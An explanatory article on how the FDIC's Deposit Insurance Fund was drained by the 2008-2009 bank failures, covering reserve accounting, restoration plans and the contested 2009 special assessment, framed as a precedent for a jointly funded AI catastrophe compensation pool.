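# How the FDIC's Deposit Insurance Fund Was Emptied and Rebuilt after 2008, and What That Implies for an AI Catastrophe Pool

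## How the Deposit Insurance Fund works

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), an independent US government agency, uses the Deposit Insurance Fund to protect depositors when a bank fails. Congress created the FDIC in 1933, after thousands of bank failures, and formed the present fund in 2006 by merging two older ones, one for banks and one for savings associations (thrifts). Banks and thrifts pay into the fund, which also earns interest, and Congress appropriates nothing for it. After the failures of 2008 and 2009, the fund's liabilities exceeded its assets for seven quarters in a row, and the surviving banks had to refill it. Proposals made since 2024 would have AI developers jointly finance compensation for catastrophic harm. Under these proposals too, one large loss may empty a fund and weaken the companies that have to refill it.

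### What the fund covers and who pays for it

Deposit insurance covers checking accounts, savings accounts, certificates of deposit and retirement accounts held as deposits. It does not cover securities or mutual funds, even those bought at a bank. The limit applies per depositor, per bank and per ownership category. For most accounts it was $100,000 until October 2008, when Congress raised it to $250,000, at first temporarily and then permanently in 2010. Retirement accounts have had the $250,000 limit since 2006, so one person with a checking account and a retirement account at the same bank can now have up to $500,000 insured there.

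According to the Congressional Research Service's 2014 overview, *Federal Deposit Insurance for Banks and Credit Unions*, depositors can typically get their insured money within one business day of a bank's closure. Most often the FDIC sells the failed bank's deposits and loans to another bank, and the customers become customers of the buyer. Depositors with more than the insured limit may have to wait a year or two for a share of what the failed bank's assets sell for. The fund has to provide cash in the meantime, because depositors want their money the next morning and the bank's loans take much longer to turn into cash.

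Every insured bank must pay into the fund. The FDIC can sue a bank for an unpaid premium, and the bank risks a penalty of up to 1 percent of the amount due for each day of delay. There were 8,305 insured institutions at the end of 2008 and 4,205 in the third quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Higher 10-Year Treasury Yield Leaves U.S. Banks With $486 Billion in Unrealized Losses*.

A bank's premium, or assessment, is its assessment rate multiplied by its assessment base. Before 2011 the base was roughly the bank's domestic deposits, including those above the insurance limit. The rate is annual and is stated in basis points (hundredths of one percent). A bank with a base of $2 billion and a rate of 6 basis points owes $1.2 million a year, or $300,000 a quarter. The FDIC normally collects each payment in arrears, at the end of the quarter after the one it covers.

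Riskier banks pay higher rates. The FDIC began sorting banks into four categories in 2007, based on their capital and supervisory rating, according to *Deposit Insurance*, a chapter of the agency's history of the crisis. The rating runs from 1 (best) to 5 and reflects capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Most banks fell into the safest category, where rates differed by at most 2 basis points. The FDIC set a small bank's rate within that range by estimating the probability that examiners would downgrade it to 3 or worse at their next visit. For banks with at least $10 billion in assets, it combined the supervisory ratings with credit ratings on the banks' long-term debt, where available.

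### Balance, cash and the reserve ratio

Much of the confusion about 2009 comes from mixing up two measures of the fund's condition. The fund balance is the fund's net worth, or assets minus liabilities. Liquid assets are the cash and Treasury securities that the FDIC can use at once to close a failed bank.

They differ mainly because the FDIC records losses before it pays for them. According to its *Annual Report 2008* (2009), when a bank is likely to fail within a year and the FDIC can reasonably estimate the cost, it books the expected loss as a liability, called the contingent loss reserve. It estimates these losses by applying expected failure and loss rates to banks according to their supervisory ratings, balance sheets and projected capital, and it reviews those closest to failure individually. The balance therefore depends partly on forecasts. It excludes losses that the FDIC considers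 reasonably possible but not probable, which appear only in the notes to the accounts.

The reserve ratio is the fund balance divided by estimated insured deposits. When the FDIC sets aside a reserve for expected failures, the balance falls, which lowers the ratio before those banks fail. Growth in insured deposits also lowers the ratio, even if the fund loses nothing.

A small hypothetical fund starts with $100 million in cash and Treasury securities, has no liabilities, and insures $8 billion of deposits. One of its member banks has $80 million of insured deposits, no other creditors, and loans that the FDIC expects to sell for $50 million.

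| $ million | Start | 1. FDIC reserves for the failure | 2. Bank fails, FDIC pays depositors | 3. FDIC sells the bank's assets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid assets | 100 | 100 | 20 | 70 |
| Claim on the failed bank, at expected value | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Contingent loss reserve | 0 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| **Fund balance** | 100 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| **Reserve ratio** | 1.25% | 0.875% | 0.875% | 0.875% |

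At step 1, the FDIC concludes that the bank will probably fail and books the expected loss of $30 million. The fund's balance drops by that amount, although the fund has not yet paid out any money.

At step 2 the bank fails and the FDIC pays out $80 million. Liquid assets fall by $80 million. In return the fund acquires a claim on the failed bank for the same $80 million, which the FDIC carries at the $50 million it expects to get back. The $30 million difference was already in the reserve, so the reserve disappears and the balance stays where it was. (The depositors move their money to other insured banks, which keeps total insured deposits at $8 billion.)

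At step 3 the FDIC sells the loans for $50 million and the cash returns to the fund. Liquid assets rise to $70 million, but the balance again stays the same because the loans sold for what the FDIC had estimated. A sale at $40 million would have lowered the balance by $10 million, and a sale at $60 million would have raised it by the same amount. Estimation errors can be large in a crisis, when nobody knows what a failed bank's loans will sell for, and the FDIC warned in its 2008 accounts that recoveries could vary significantly from its estimates.

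When the FDIC expects several banks to fail, the fund can have a positive balance but too little cash to pay depositors on time, or a negative balance but plenty of cash for the moment. Suppose the fund has $100 million in cash and the FDIC expects three banks of this kind to fail. It reserves $90 million, which leaves a balance of $10 million, but if all three fail in the same month, the fund needs $240 million to pay their depositors. If the FDIC instead expects four to fail, it reserves $120 million. The balance falls to minus $20 million as soon as the FDIC books the reserve, though the fund still has all $100 million in cash.

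A premium that banks owe and pay now raises both the fund's cash and its balance. The FDIC also has a legal right to borrow from the Treasury, but a loan leaves the balance unchanged because it adds equal amounts of cash and debt.

### The government's promise to depositors

Neither measure limits what insured depositors can claim. The *Federal Deposit Insurance Reform Conforming Amendments Act of 2005* (U.S. Congress, 2006) requires every insured bank to display a sign stating that insured deposits are backed by the full faith and credit of the US government. That phrase refers to the government's general commitment to pay its obligations, which does not depend on the state of the fund.

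The legal basis is a little less firm than the sign suggests. Jones (1988), in *Meaning of "Deposits Backed by Full Faith and Credit of U.S. Government"*, gave the FDIC legal staff's view of an earlier statute, from 1987, with similar language. Jones read it as an expression of intent that Congress would take whatever further steps were necessary if claims from insured deposits exceeded the resources of the insurance funds. But the FDIC had no authority to issue a binding opinion, and the Attorney General and the courts had the final say. One federal district court had found a clear guarantee, for which Congress need not appropriate money until it thought this necessary. But Jones pointed out that the court did not need to find a guarantee to decide its case.

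The promise to insured depositors does not depend on the fund's balance, but if the fund and its borrowing ran out, Congress might have to pass new legislation to keep it. The Congressional Research Service likewise wrote that further legislation might be needed if claims exceeded the reserves. Congress has not had to do this, and the FDIC says no depositor has lost any insured money since coverage began in January 1934.

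Banks must pay to make up any shortfall in the fund, and the law determines how quickly they must do so.

### The rules of 2005 and the fund before the crisis

When the crisis began, the fund operated under the Federal Deposit Insurance Reform Act of 2005, which became law in February 2006 as part of the *Deficit Reduction Act of 2005*. The Reform Act required the FDIC to set a target for the reserve ratio each year, between 1.15 and 1.50 percent. The agency had to consider the risk of losses, allow the target to rise in good times and fall in bad ones, and try to prevent sharp swings in the rates that banks pay. It chose 1.25 percent for 2007 and 2008.

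If the fund grew too large, the FDIC had to give money back to the banks. When the ratio ended a calendar year above 1.50 percent, the FDIC paid out everything above that level as dividends. When it ended between 1.35 and 1.50 percent, the FDIC paid out half of the amount above 1.35 percent. At a ratio of 1.45 percent, the invented fund would hold $116 million, which is $8 million above the 1.35 percent level, so the FDIC would have to pay out $4 million. The FDIC could suspend dividends only if it found a significant risk of high losses in the coming year. The dividend rule worked against the Act's aim of building up the fund in favorable conditions, because it paid out money in those same conditions. No dividends were paid under the rule, since the ratio never reached 1.35 percent while it was in force.

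The FDIC had to adopt a restoration plan within 90 days if the reserve ratio fell below 1.15 percent, or if the agency projected it would within six months. The plan had to bring the ratio back to 1.15 percent within five years. The FDIC could take longer if it found this necessary because of "extraordinary circumstances", which the Act did not define. It also had to publish its reasoning within 30 days of putting the plan into effect.

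How much banks must pay under such a plan depends on deposit growth as well as the size of the loss. After its one failure, the invented fund has $70 million and needs $92 million to reach 1.15 percent of $8 billion, a gap of $22 million. If its members have a combined assessment base of $11 billion, a rate of 10 basis points raises $11 million a year and closes the gap in two years, leaving aside interest, running costs and further failures. But if insured deposits grow by 5 percent a year over those two years, they reach $8.82 billion, and $92 million is only 1.04 percent of that. The fund would still be more than $9 million short of 1.15 percent, even though the banks had paid the original $22 million.

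The real fund had already eroded slowly in this way. From 1996 to 2006, the law barred the FDIC from charging well-capitalized, highly rated banks unless the reserve ratio dropped below 1.25 percent. At least 90 percent of banks therefore paid nothing at any given time, and the ratio fell from 1.33 to 1.21 percent as insured deposits grew. The 2005 Act ended that exemption but gave about $4.7 billion in credits to banks that had helped rebuild the insurance funds in the early and mid-1990s. In 2007, those credits covered $3.1 billion of the $3.7 billion that banks would otherwise have owed, and the ratio ended the year at 1.22 percent.

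If banks had paid that $3.1 billion in cash, the ratio would have been about 1.29 percent. The FDIC recorded $643 million in assessments for 2007 and $2.5 billion in interest on its Treasury securities, so most of the fund's income just before the crisis came from its investments.

At the end of 2007, the fund still looked sound by the ordinary standards of an insurer. Its balance was $52.4 billion, with about $50.8 billion of that in cash and Treasury securities. Its contingent loss reserve was $124 million, so the FDIC foresaw hardly any failures in the year ahead. Yet a net loss of some $3 billion, less than 6 percent of the fund, would have been enough to force the FDIC into a restoration plan. The balance was 1.22 percent of insured deposits, which implies deposits of roughly $4.3 trillion, so the fund would have fallen below the 1.15 percent threshold for a restoration plan at about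 $49.4 billion.

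## 2007–2008: The first losses and the first restoration plan

Only three insured banks failed in 2007, after two years with no failures, according to the FDIC's history of the crisis. The agency still expected little trouble in early 2008. It left premium rates unchanged for the year, and as of March 31 it had set aside $583 million for all the bank failures it expected. The fund balance had just peaked at $52.8 billion, and nine months later it had fallen to $17.3 billion.

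### The fund quarter by quarter

The FDIC's quarterly statistics and the accounts of its finance office show how the fund shrank.

| End of | Fund balance ($ billion) | Contingent loss reserve ($ billion) | Cash and Treasury securities ($ billion) | Insured deposits ($ billion) | Reserve ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2007 | 52.4 | 0.1 | 50.8 | 4,292 | 1.22% |
| March 2008 | 52.8 | 0.6 | 51.7 | 4,438 | 1.19% |
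| June 2008 | 45.2 | 10.6 | 52.5 | 4,468 | 1.01% |
| September 2008 | 34.6 | 11.7 | 33.4 | 4,548 | 0.76% |
| December 2008, preliminary | 18.9 | 22.4 | 28.9 | 4,757 | 0.40% |
| December 2008, audited | 17.3 | 24.0 | 28.9 | 4,757 | 0.36% |

In the first quarter the balance rose by $430 million, but the ratio fell because insured deposits grew by 3.4 percent. By the end of March the fund was only about $1.8 billion above the 1.15 percent level that would trigger a restoration plan.

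### IndyMac and Washington Mutual

In the second quarter the contingent loss reserve rose by $10 billion, mainly because of IndyMac Bank, a mortgage lender in Pasadena, California, with roughly $30 billion in assets. The FDIC's *Second Quarter 2008 CFO Report to the Board* (App and Edwards, 2008) attributed $8.9 billion of the reserve to IndyMac. The FDIC expected to lose only $216 million on the two banks that failed during the quarter, one in Arkansas and one in Minnesota.

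The balance fell by $7.6 billion, less than the rise in the reserve, because premiums and interest brought in $1.3 billion and a change in how the FDIC valued its Treasury securities added another $1.6 billion. The FDIC had valued most of them at close to their purchase cost because it intended to hold them until they matured. Once it faced the possibility of selling them to pay for failures, accounting rules required it to use market prices, which were higher. Without this change, the ratio at the end of June would have been about 0.98 percent instead of 1.01 percent.

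The fund had spent hardly any of its cash by then. Regulators closed IndyMac on July 11, and that month the FDIC paid out $14.5 billion for IndyMac and two smaller failures. Of this, $11.5 billion went to insured depositors and $3 billion to running IndyMac's successor. The June accounts already included the expected loss from IndyMac, so its failure did not lower the fund's balance again.

App and Edwards presented those accounts on August 21, almost six weeks after IndyMac closed, so the FDIC may have set the $8.9 billion with hindsight. The March reserve is better evidence of what the agency foresaw. It covered the whole industry but was only about a fifteenth of the loss the FDIC booked for IndyMac one quarter later.

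The FDIC moved most of IndyMac's insured deposits and nearly all its assets to a new bank, IndyMac Federal, which it ran until it could find a buyer. By the end of the year it had put $9.4 billion into the new bank. In a Congressional Research Service report, *The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC)*, Getter and Gonzales (2009) estimated that about 60,000 of the mortgages that came with IndyMac were more than 60 days overdue, in bankruptcy or in foreclosure. The FDIC suspended most foreclosures on loans that IndyMac owned and offered many borrowers lower payments, because in its experience loans that borrowers kept paying brought in more than loans in default.

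The FDIC kept its estimate of the loss from IndyMac at $8.9 billion through September, then raised it to $10.7 billion in the fourth quarter. The new estimate was about a third of the bank's assets and 60 percent of the $17.9 billion that the FDIC expected to lose on all 25 failures of 2008.

Washington Mutual failed in September with $299 billion in assets and $188 billion in deposits. It was about ten times as large as IndyMac and the largest bank that had ever failed in the United States. Its failure cost the fund nothing because JPMorgan Chase acquired the assets and took over all the deposits, including those above the insurance limit (App and Edwards, 2008, *Third Quarter 2008 CFO Report to the Board*). The FDIC therefore had no depositors to pay and no loans to sell.

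This was possible only because a buyer thought the bank was worth at least as much as the debts that came with it, and was strong enough to buy it during a crisis. Without such a buyer, a loss of 12 percent of Washington Mutual's assets would have exceeded the fund's entire balance at the end of September.

### The year-end accounts

In the second half of the year, most of the new losses came from banks that had not yet failed. At the end of June, the reserve contained about $1.7 billion for banks other than IndyMac. IndyMac then failed and its loss was removed from the reserve, but the reserve still grew to $11.7 billion by the end of September and roughly doubled in the fourth quarter. The number of banks on the FDIC's problem list rose from 76 to 252 over the year.

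Two sets of figures exist for the end of 2008. App and Edwards's *Fourth Quarter 2008 CFO Report to the Board* (2009), from March 2009, gave a preliminary balance of $18.9 billion and a ratio of 0.40 percent. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the fund for Congress, finished its work in May. The GAO's *Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation Funds' 2008 and 2007 Financial Statements* (2009) shows a balance of $17.3 billion and a ratio of 0.36 percent. The balances differ because the contingent loss reserve was $1.613 billion larger in the audited accounts, at $23.981 billion instead of $22.368 billion. The fund had the same amount of cash and Treasury securities in both versions.

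The audited balance did not account for all the losses the fund might face. The GAO reported that the fund could lose a further $25.1 billion if vulnerable banks failed, which was more than it had left.

The increase in the insurance limit to $250,000, which Congress passed on October 3, had no effect on these ratios. The law required the FDIC to ignore the temporary increase when setting premiums, so the FDIC left the newly covered deposits out of the ratio. It noted that it would have to count them if Congress kept the higher limit indefinitely. The FDIC's figures therefore contradict Getter and Gonzales, who listed the increase, along with the bank failures, as a reason the ratio had dropped below the required range. The ratio had also fallen below 1.15 percent by June, months before the limit changed.

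Insured deposits grew by 10.8 percent over the year under the old limits. This growth explains only about 4 of the 86 basis points by which the ratio fell, and losses explain the rest. It mainly raised the balance needed for a ratio of 1.15 percent, which rose by $5.3 billion to $54.7 billion. That increase was more than the $3.0 billion in premiums the fund earned in 2008.

### The plan of October 7

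By October the law required the FDIC to act, because the ratio had fallen below 1.15 percent in June and the agency expected it to stay below that level. On October 6, the FDIC's research staff recommended a restoration plan to the board in *Restoration Plan, Notice of Proposed Rulemaking on Risk-Based Assessments* (Murton, 2008), and the board adopted one the next day. The plan was to bring the ratio back to at least 1.15 percent by the end of 2013. The FDIC's best estimate was that bank failures from 2008 through 2013 would cost about $40 billion. With the higher premiums it proposed, it expected the ratio to reach 1.26 percent by the deadline.

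The FDIC made the increase through a separate regulation, *Risk Based Assessments* (2008), published on December 22. It raised every bank's annual rate by 7 basis points for the first quarter of 2009. Rates had ranged from 5 basis points for the safest banks to 43 for the riskiest, and the new range was 12 to 50. For a bank with an assessment base of $2 billion, going from 6 to 13 basis points raised the quarterly bill from $300,000 to $650,000. The FDIC expected to raise just over $2.3 billion for the quarter, about twice what the old rates would have raised, and to collect it at the end of June.

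Because every bank's rate rose by the same amount, the safest banks had the largest proportional increase. The lowest rate more than doubled, while the highest rose by about a sixth. The FDIC planned to correct this from April 2009 with a new schedule that charged more for risky sources of funding, such as deposits obtained through brokers.

Banks objected to the size and timing of the increase. One trade group estimated that it would cut the industry's pre-tax income by 7 percent or more, at a time when banks needed to build up capital. Others warned that banks would lend less. One commenter wanted the largest banks to refill the fund, arguing that the plan penalized well-run community banks. The FDIC expected a smaller effect, with the increase cutting first-quarter pre-tax income by 3.4 percent at profitable banks and adding 2 percent to the losses of unprofitable ones.

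Many of the objections concerned the deadline. Banks asked the FDIC to use the exception for "extraordinary circumstances" and take six, seven or even ten years instead of five. One trade group pointed out that the government had just used emergency powers, on October 13, to let the FDIC guarantee new bank debt and large non-interest-bearing accounts. It argued that this step alone showed that circumstances were extraordinary. (Fees from participating banks financed those guarantees, separately from the fund.)

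The FDIC agreed that sharp premium increases in hard times were undesirable, but it called a longer deadline "premature" because future losses and deposit growth were uncertain. It blamed the fund's low reserves on the premium credits of 2007. It promised to update its projections at least twice a year and adjust rates as needed. It noted that the pre-2006 law would have required it either to charge an average of at least 23 basis points or to restore the ratio to 1.25 percent within a year.

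### Which assumptions failed first

In the December regulation, the FDIC forecast where the fund would stand at the end of the month, but the audited accounts later showed that the forecast was wrong.

| End of 2008 | FDIC forecast, December 2008 | Audited result |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the year's failures | $18.9 billion | $17.9 billion |
| Contingent loss reserve | $11.5 billion | $24.0 billion |
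| Fund balance | $28.0 billion | $17.3 billion |
| Insured deposits | $4,600 billion | $4,757 billion |
| Reserve ratio | 0.61% | 0.36% |

The FDIC slightly overestimated the cost of the banks that had already failed, but greatly underestimated the reserve it would need for banks that were still open. It had assumed that the reserve would stay near its September level, with newly troubled banks adding about as much to it as failing banks took out. Instead, the reserve was $12.5 billion above the forecast, which more than accounts for the $10.7 billion shortfall in the fund's balance.

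The assumption about deposits failed at the same time. The FDIC had planned for insured deposits to grow by 5 to 6 percent a year, but they grew by 4.6 percent in the fourth quarter alone. It had considered that frightened savers might move money into insured accounts, yet still used a rate close to the average of the previous five to ten years. This error lowered the year-end ratio by only about 1 basis point.

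The FDIC also thought that the fund was close to its low point. It expected to add only $1.1 billion for insurance losses in the first quarter of 2009, and it projected that the ratio would edge up to 0.63 percent by the end of March and reach 1.21 percent by the end of 2013. By the time it made these projections, it had raised its estimate of failure costs for 2008 through 2013 to just over $42 billion. It booked almost all of that amount in 2008, when its audited insurance losses were $41.8 billion.

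This left the plan with almost no room for further losses. If premiums had grown by 5 percent a year from $2.3 billion a quarter, banks would have paid about $51 billion over five years. If insured deposits had grown at the same rate, the fund would have needed $52.5 billion to reach 1.15 percent, even without another loss. Interest and running costs would have roughly cancelled out, based on the FDIC's forecasts for the next two quarters. In February 2009, the FDIC extended the deadline to seven years, about two months after calling a longer deadline premature.

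## February–September 2009: The special assessment

On February 27, 2009, the FDIC's board extended the deadline and voted to charge every insured bank a special assessment of 20 basis points of its domestic deposits, on top of regular premiums. The FDIC would impose the assessment on June 30 and collect it in a single payment on September 30, rather than in quarterly instalments like regular premiums. A safe bank with an assessment base of $2 billion would owe $4 million, compared with $2.4 million to $3.2 million in regular premiums for a whole year under the new rates.

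The charge would raise about $15 billion, five times the fund's 2008 premium income, according to American Banker's *FDIC's New Assessment Lambasted as Unfair* (2009). With regular premiums, banks would owe about $27 billion for the year. The vote was 4 to 1, with John Reich, the director of the Office of Thrift Supervision, opposed.

### Why the FDIC wanted to stay above zero

The FDIC's loss forecast had doubled since October 2008, when it was $40 billion. By late February, Murton (2009), in *Final Rule on Risk-Based Assessments*, estimated losses of $65 billion for 2009 through 2013, in addition to about $18 billion for 2008. Murton projected that regular premiums alone, at new rates starting from 12 basis points, would raise the reserve ratio to only 0.58 percent by the end of 2013. The fund balance might fall to zero or below before the end of 2009.

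To meet the five-year deadline, the FDIC would have had to raise the lowest rate to 20 basis points a year. Instead, it extended the deadline to December 31, 2015, using the "extraordinary circumstances" exception it had declined to use in December 2008. In the *Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation Amended Restoration Plan* (2009), the agency cited falling bank earnings and capital, strained credit markets and the prospect of a long recession. Banks' losses in the fourth quarter of 2008 were the largest in 25 years of quarterly reporting. Those results were new, but many of the other problems were already visible in December, when banks asked for more time.

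The later deadline let the FDIC charge lower regular premiums, which by itself would have left the fund with less money in 2009. The special assessment was meant to fill that gap. The FDIC expected it to add about 32 basis points to the reserve ratio and keep the fund's balance above zero.

No law required the balance to stay positive. The FDIC's interim rule, *Assessments* (2009), argued that a balance near or below zero "could create public confusion" about the agency's ability to close failing banks quickly and protect depositors. Sheila Bair, the FDIC's chairman, warned bankers in a March 2 letter that without the charge, the fund "could become insolvent this year". The line soon appeared in the press and in Naked Capitalism's *FDIC Insurance Fund May Run Dry This Year* (2009).

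A month later, in *The Remarks of FDIC Chairman Sheila C. Bair*, Bair (2009) assured bankers that the FDIC would not run out of money, because the US government stood behind it. Her speech was about the government's promise to depositors, so it did not contradict the letter, which was about the fund's net worth. But newspaper readers could easily take "insolvent" to mean that deposits were at risk, a confusion the FDIC hoped to avoid.

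The FDIC could have borrowed from the Treasury, but a loan would not have raised the fund's balance. It also wanted to reserve its credit line for unexpected losses and have banks pay for the expected ones. Bair told the bankers that taxpayer funding would start a new debate about the government's role in insured banks and associate all of them with bailouts.

### What banks objected to

The FDIC received more than 14,000 comment letters, and the vast majority warned that the charge could do significant harm at a very difficult time. Nelson (2009), writing on March 31 for the Clearing House Association, a group of major commercial banks, gave the example of a bank that earns 50 basis points on its deposits before tax and would lose 40 percent of those earnings to the charge. The FDIC estimated that profitable banks would lose 10 to 13 percent of their pre-tax income, which implies that as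 a group they earned roughly 150 to 200 basis points on deposits. Nelson's example therefore describes a bank with unusually thin profits, but such banks did exist. The president of a Nebraska bank with $30 million in assets told American Banker that the premium would exceed half of the bank's earnings for the previous year.

Nelson also estimated that the charge could reduce lending by $145 billion, assuming each dollar of lost capital removes ten dollars of loans. The Independent Bankers Association of Texas (2009) used a multiple of eight. Both figures are better read as upper limits, because a bank with spare capital can absorb a charge without cutting its loans by a multiple of the charge.

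Nelson also argued that the charge could increase the fund's losses from later bank failures. Banks that reported losses because of the charge would be more likely to fail, and healthier banks would have less capital to bid for failed ones. The FDIC might then lack buyers as strong as JPMorgan Chase had been for Washington Mutual.

Some banks feared that the charge would hurt their financial ratios and lead examiners to lower their ratings, which would raise their premiums further. The FDIC promised to tell examiners to disregard the payment when rating banks, but banks would still lose the capital.

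Most of the letters accepted that banks had to refill the fund and asked for more time. The Texas Bankers Association (2009) wanted to spread the cost over ten years. But accounting rules required banks to book the full amount in the quarter the FDIC fixed it, even if they paid in instalments. To avoid this, Nelson proposed that the FDIC fix the amounts in stages: 5 basis points in June 2009, 5 in March 2010 and 10 in March 2011, with a review before each later stage.

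Other letters proposed that the FDIC borrow from the banks, sell them a stake in the fund or issue long-term bonds. The FDIC replied that borrowing from banks, like borrowing from the Treasury, would not raise the fund's balance. Selling stakes or setting up a body to issue bonds would require new legislation. Banks might also soon have to write down their stakes, because the fund's net worth was falling toward zero.

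### The final rule and the smaller charge

On May 22 the board adopted a final rule, published in the Federal Register as *Special Assessments* (2009), that cut the charge by almost two-thirds and changed its base. Each bank would pay 5 basis points of the difference between its total assets and its Tier 1 capital, which consists mainly of shareholders' equity. The FDIC subtracted capital to avoid penalizing banks for holding more of it. It also capped each bank's charge at 10 basis points of its regular assessment base, which was roughly its domestic deposits.

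| | Interim rule, February | Final rule, May |
|---|---|---|
| Rate and base | 20 basis points of domestic deposits | 5 basis points of assets minus Tier 1 capital, capped at 10 basis points of the regular base |
| Equivalent rate on the regular base | 20 basis points | About 7⅓ basis points |
| Revenue | $15 billion (expected) | $5.5 billion |
| Effect on the reserve ratio | About +32 basis points | About +10 basis points |
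| Effect on profitable banks' pre-tax income | 10 to 13% lower | 5.1% lower |
| Effect on the industry's capital | 0.7% lower | 0.2% lower |
| Banks pushed below equity of 4% of assets | 9 to 13 | 2 |

The estimates of the effects on banks rest on somewhat different assumptions about their earnings, so the two columns are only roughly comparable.

The FDIC cut the charge even though its outlook for bank failures had not improved. In *Final Rule on Special Assessment*, Murton (2009) had just raised the five-year loss forecast from $65 billion to $70 billion and still projected that the fund's balance would be negative by the end of the year if banks paid only regular premiums.

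The main reason was that Congress had enlarged the FDIC's Treasury credit line two days earlier. The FDIC had set the original charge partly to give the fund a cushion against unforeseen losses, and the credit line could now provide that cushion.

The rest of the reduction came from a surcharge on debt that the FDIC guaranteed. The FDIC kept its regular guarantee fees apart from the fund, but it put the surcharge, which began in April 2009, directly into the fund. According to Strand (2009), an economist at the American Bankers Association, banks paid an extra 10 basis points a year on debt issued through June and 25 on debt issued later, while holding companies paid 20 and then 50. A holding company that issued $1 billion of three-year debt in May would therefore have owed the fund $6 million.

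Only 55.7 percent of insured banks had joined the guarantee program, but all insured banks would have had to pay if it lost money. The surcharge compensated the banks that had not joined for this risk, and Strand's association supported it. The surcharge could not have replaced much of the special assessment. Cutting the assessment from $15 billion to $5.5 billion left a gap of $9.5 billion, and covering that with the surcharge, even at its highest rate, would have required more than $600 billion of new three-year debt. The FDIC wrote that the surcharge allowed it to reduce the assessment only "somewhat".

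### Two banks under the two versions

Two hypothetical banks show how the new base shifted the cost. Bank A is a community bank that gets nearly all its funding from deposits. Bank B is a very large bank that also borrows heavily in the markets and abroad.

| | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| Total assets | $1 billion | $1 trillion |
| Tier 1 capital | $100 million | $80 billion |
| Domestic deposits | $850 million | $400 billion |
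| **February version:** 20 basis points of deposits | **$1.7 million** | **$800 million** |
| 5 basis points of assets minus Tier 1 capital | $450,000 | $460 million |
| Cap: 10 basis points of deposits | $850,000 | $400 million |
| **Final charge** | **$450,000** | **$400 million** |
| For comparison: 7⅓ basis points of deposits | $623,000 | $293 million |

Bank A's bill falls by 74 percent and Bank B's by half. Both pay less because the total is smaller. The last row is a better test of the new base because it shows what each would have paid if the FDIC had raised the same smaller total from deposits. Compared with those amounts, Bank A pays 28 percent less under the new base and Bank B pays 36 percent more.

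The cap applies when a bank's assets minus Tier 1 capital are more than twice its domestic deposits, as they are at Bank B. Because the cap is half the February rate on the same deposits, no bank could pay more than half what it would have owed under that version.

### Who should pay

Community banks had campaigned for the change. Collins (2009), writing for state associations of community bankers, argued that large banks had destabilized the economy through risky practices and then received billions of dollars in public aid. On this view, assets were a better guide to risk than deposits. On the day of the February vote, the Treasury increased its stake in Citigroup. One community banker asked in American Banker why he paid under the same formula as Citibank.

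Large banks replied that small banks had emptied the fund. In a second letter, dated May 21, Nelson (2009) counted 58 failures since the start of 2008. The only failed bank with more than $50 billion in assets had cost the fund nothing, and the other 57 averaged $1.5 billion in assets. The Consumer Bankers Association (2009) wrote that Continental Illinois, in 1984, was the only one of the largest banks that had ever caused the fund a loss.

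John Dugan, the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervised national banks and sat on the FDIC's board, took the same side. He had supported a special assessment in February but refused to support the final rule. Dugan (2009) pointed out that banks with more than $10 billion in assets already paid nearly 70 percent of regular premiums and would now pay 76 percent of this charge. He attributed many of the failures to commercial real estate loans funded with deposits obtained through brokers, and argued that large banks had not forced small ones to lend this way.

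Dugan and the large banks were right about which failures had cost the fund money, but it is less clear that this settles who should have paid. The fund was spared losses on some of the largest banks partly because the government supported them by other means, as it did with Citigroup. The small banks that were billed had not caused the losses either, since the banks that had were gone. Dugan was in effect holding the surviving small banks responsible for failed banks of similar size.

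The FDIC hardly engaged with any of this. It wrote that the special assessment was intended to rebuild the fund, not to reflect the risk of failure, and that the new base "better balances the burden". Dugan called the case for the change "exceptionally thin", with some justification. The FDIC could have defended the change on the basis of ability to pay, but it did not develop that argument.

The way the FDIC made the change also drew criticism. The interim rule had mentioned a different base only in one of six questions to commenters. Press reports revealed the specific proposal three days before the vote, which left large banks almost no time to respond. Nelson warned that an assessment based on assets would fall hardest on a bank with mostly wholesale business and few deposits. The deposit-based cap largely addressed that problem, but Nelson thought the need for it confirmed that assets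 were the wrong base.

The dispute was over modest sums. Raising the large banks' share from about 70 to 76 percent of $5.5 billion moved about $330 million onto them. For the 4,479 banks with assets of $165 million or less, the new base reduced their share from 3.8 to 2.8 percent, a saving of about $12,000 per bank. The cut in the total charge made a far larger difference to nearly every bank than the new base did.

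### The power to charge again

The final rule also allowed the board to impose up to two more charges, on September 30 and December 31, each up to 5 basis points with the same base and cap. The board could impose one if the FDIC estimated that the reserve ratio would fall close to or below zero at the end of the quarter, or to a level the board believed would damage public confidence. Staff would make the estimate shortly before the quarter ended, and banks would pay about three months later. The power expired on January 1, 2010.

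In its May 22 press release, the FDIC (2009) projected that the fund would stay "low but positive" through 2009 and start to grow in 2010, but Bair called an additional charge in the fourth quarter "probable". The arrangement resembled the staged approach Nelson had suggested, but spread over seven months instead of almost two years.

Dugan objected that the three charges together could total 22 basis points of deposits, more than the original 20, and that the FDIC could impose the last two without seeking further comment. For individual banks, the total would range from 15 basis points for a bank funded almost entirely by deposits to 30 for one that reached the cap each time. Dugan favored a maximum of 10 for the year, which would have kept the balance positive under the projections at the time.

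Dugan objected more strongly to the trigger, which created a presumption that banks should pay more whenever the balance approached zero. The fund had fallen below zero before without alarming depositors, and a credit line is partly meant to spread costs over time. Dugan thought that in a deep recession, the harm from charging banks early deserved as much weight as the possible harm to confidence. The board never used the power, and the FDIC instead collected future premiums in advance.

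### Did the charge fail, or was it too small?

Banks paid the $5.5 billion on September 30. The fund had already booked it as revenue in June, so the payment added cash but did not change the balance, which was below zero that day. In its history of the crisis, the FDIC acknowledged that the special assessment had not achieved its objective. The balance ended the year at minus $20.9 billion.

The May projection had left little room for error. At the end of 2008 the fund had a balance of $17.3 billion and a contingent loss reserve of $24.0 billion, so it could absorb $41.3 billion of losses before its balance reached zero. Expected regular premiums of about $12 billion and the special assessment raised that capacity to roughly $59 billion, leaving aside interest, running costs and the surcharge. The FDIC forecast $70 billion of losses over five years, the great majority of them in 2009 and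 2010. Because the agency reserves for failures in advance, many of the 2010 losses would appear in the 2009 accounts. The balance could stay positive only if the FDIC recorded at least $11 billion of the expected losses after 2009.

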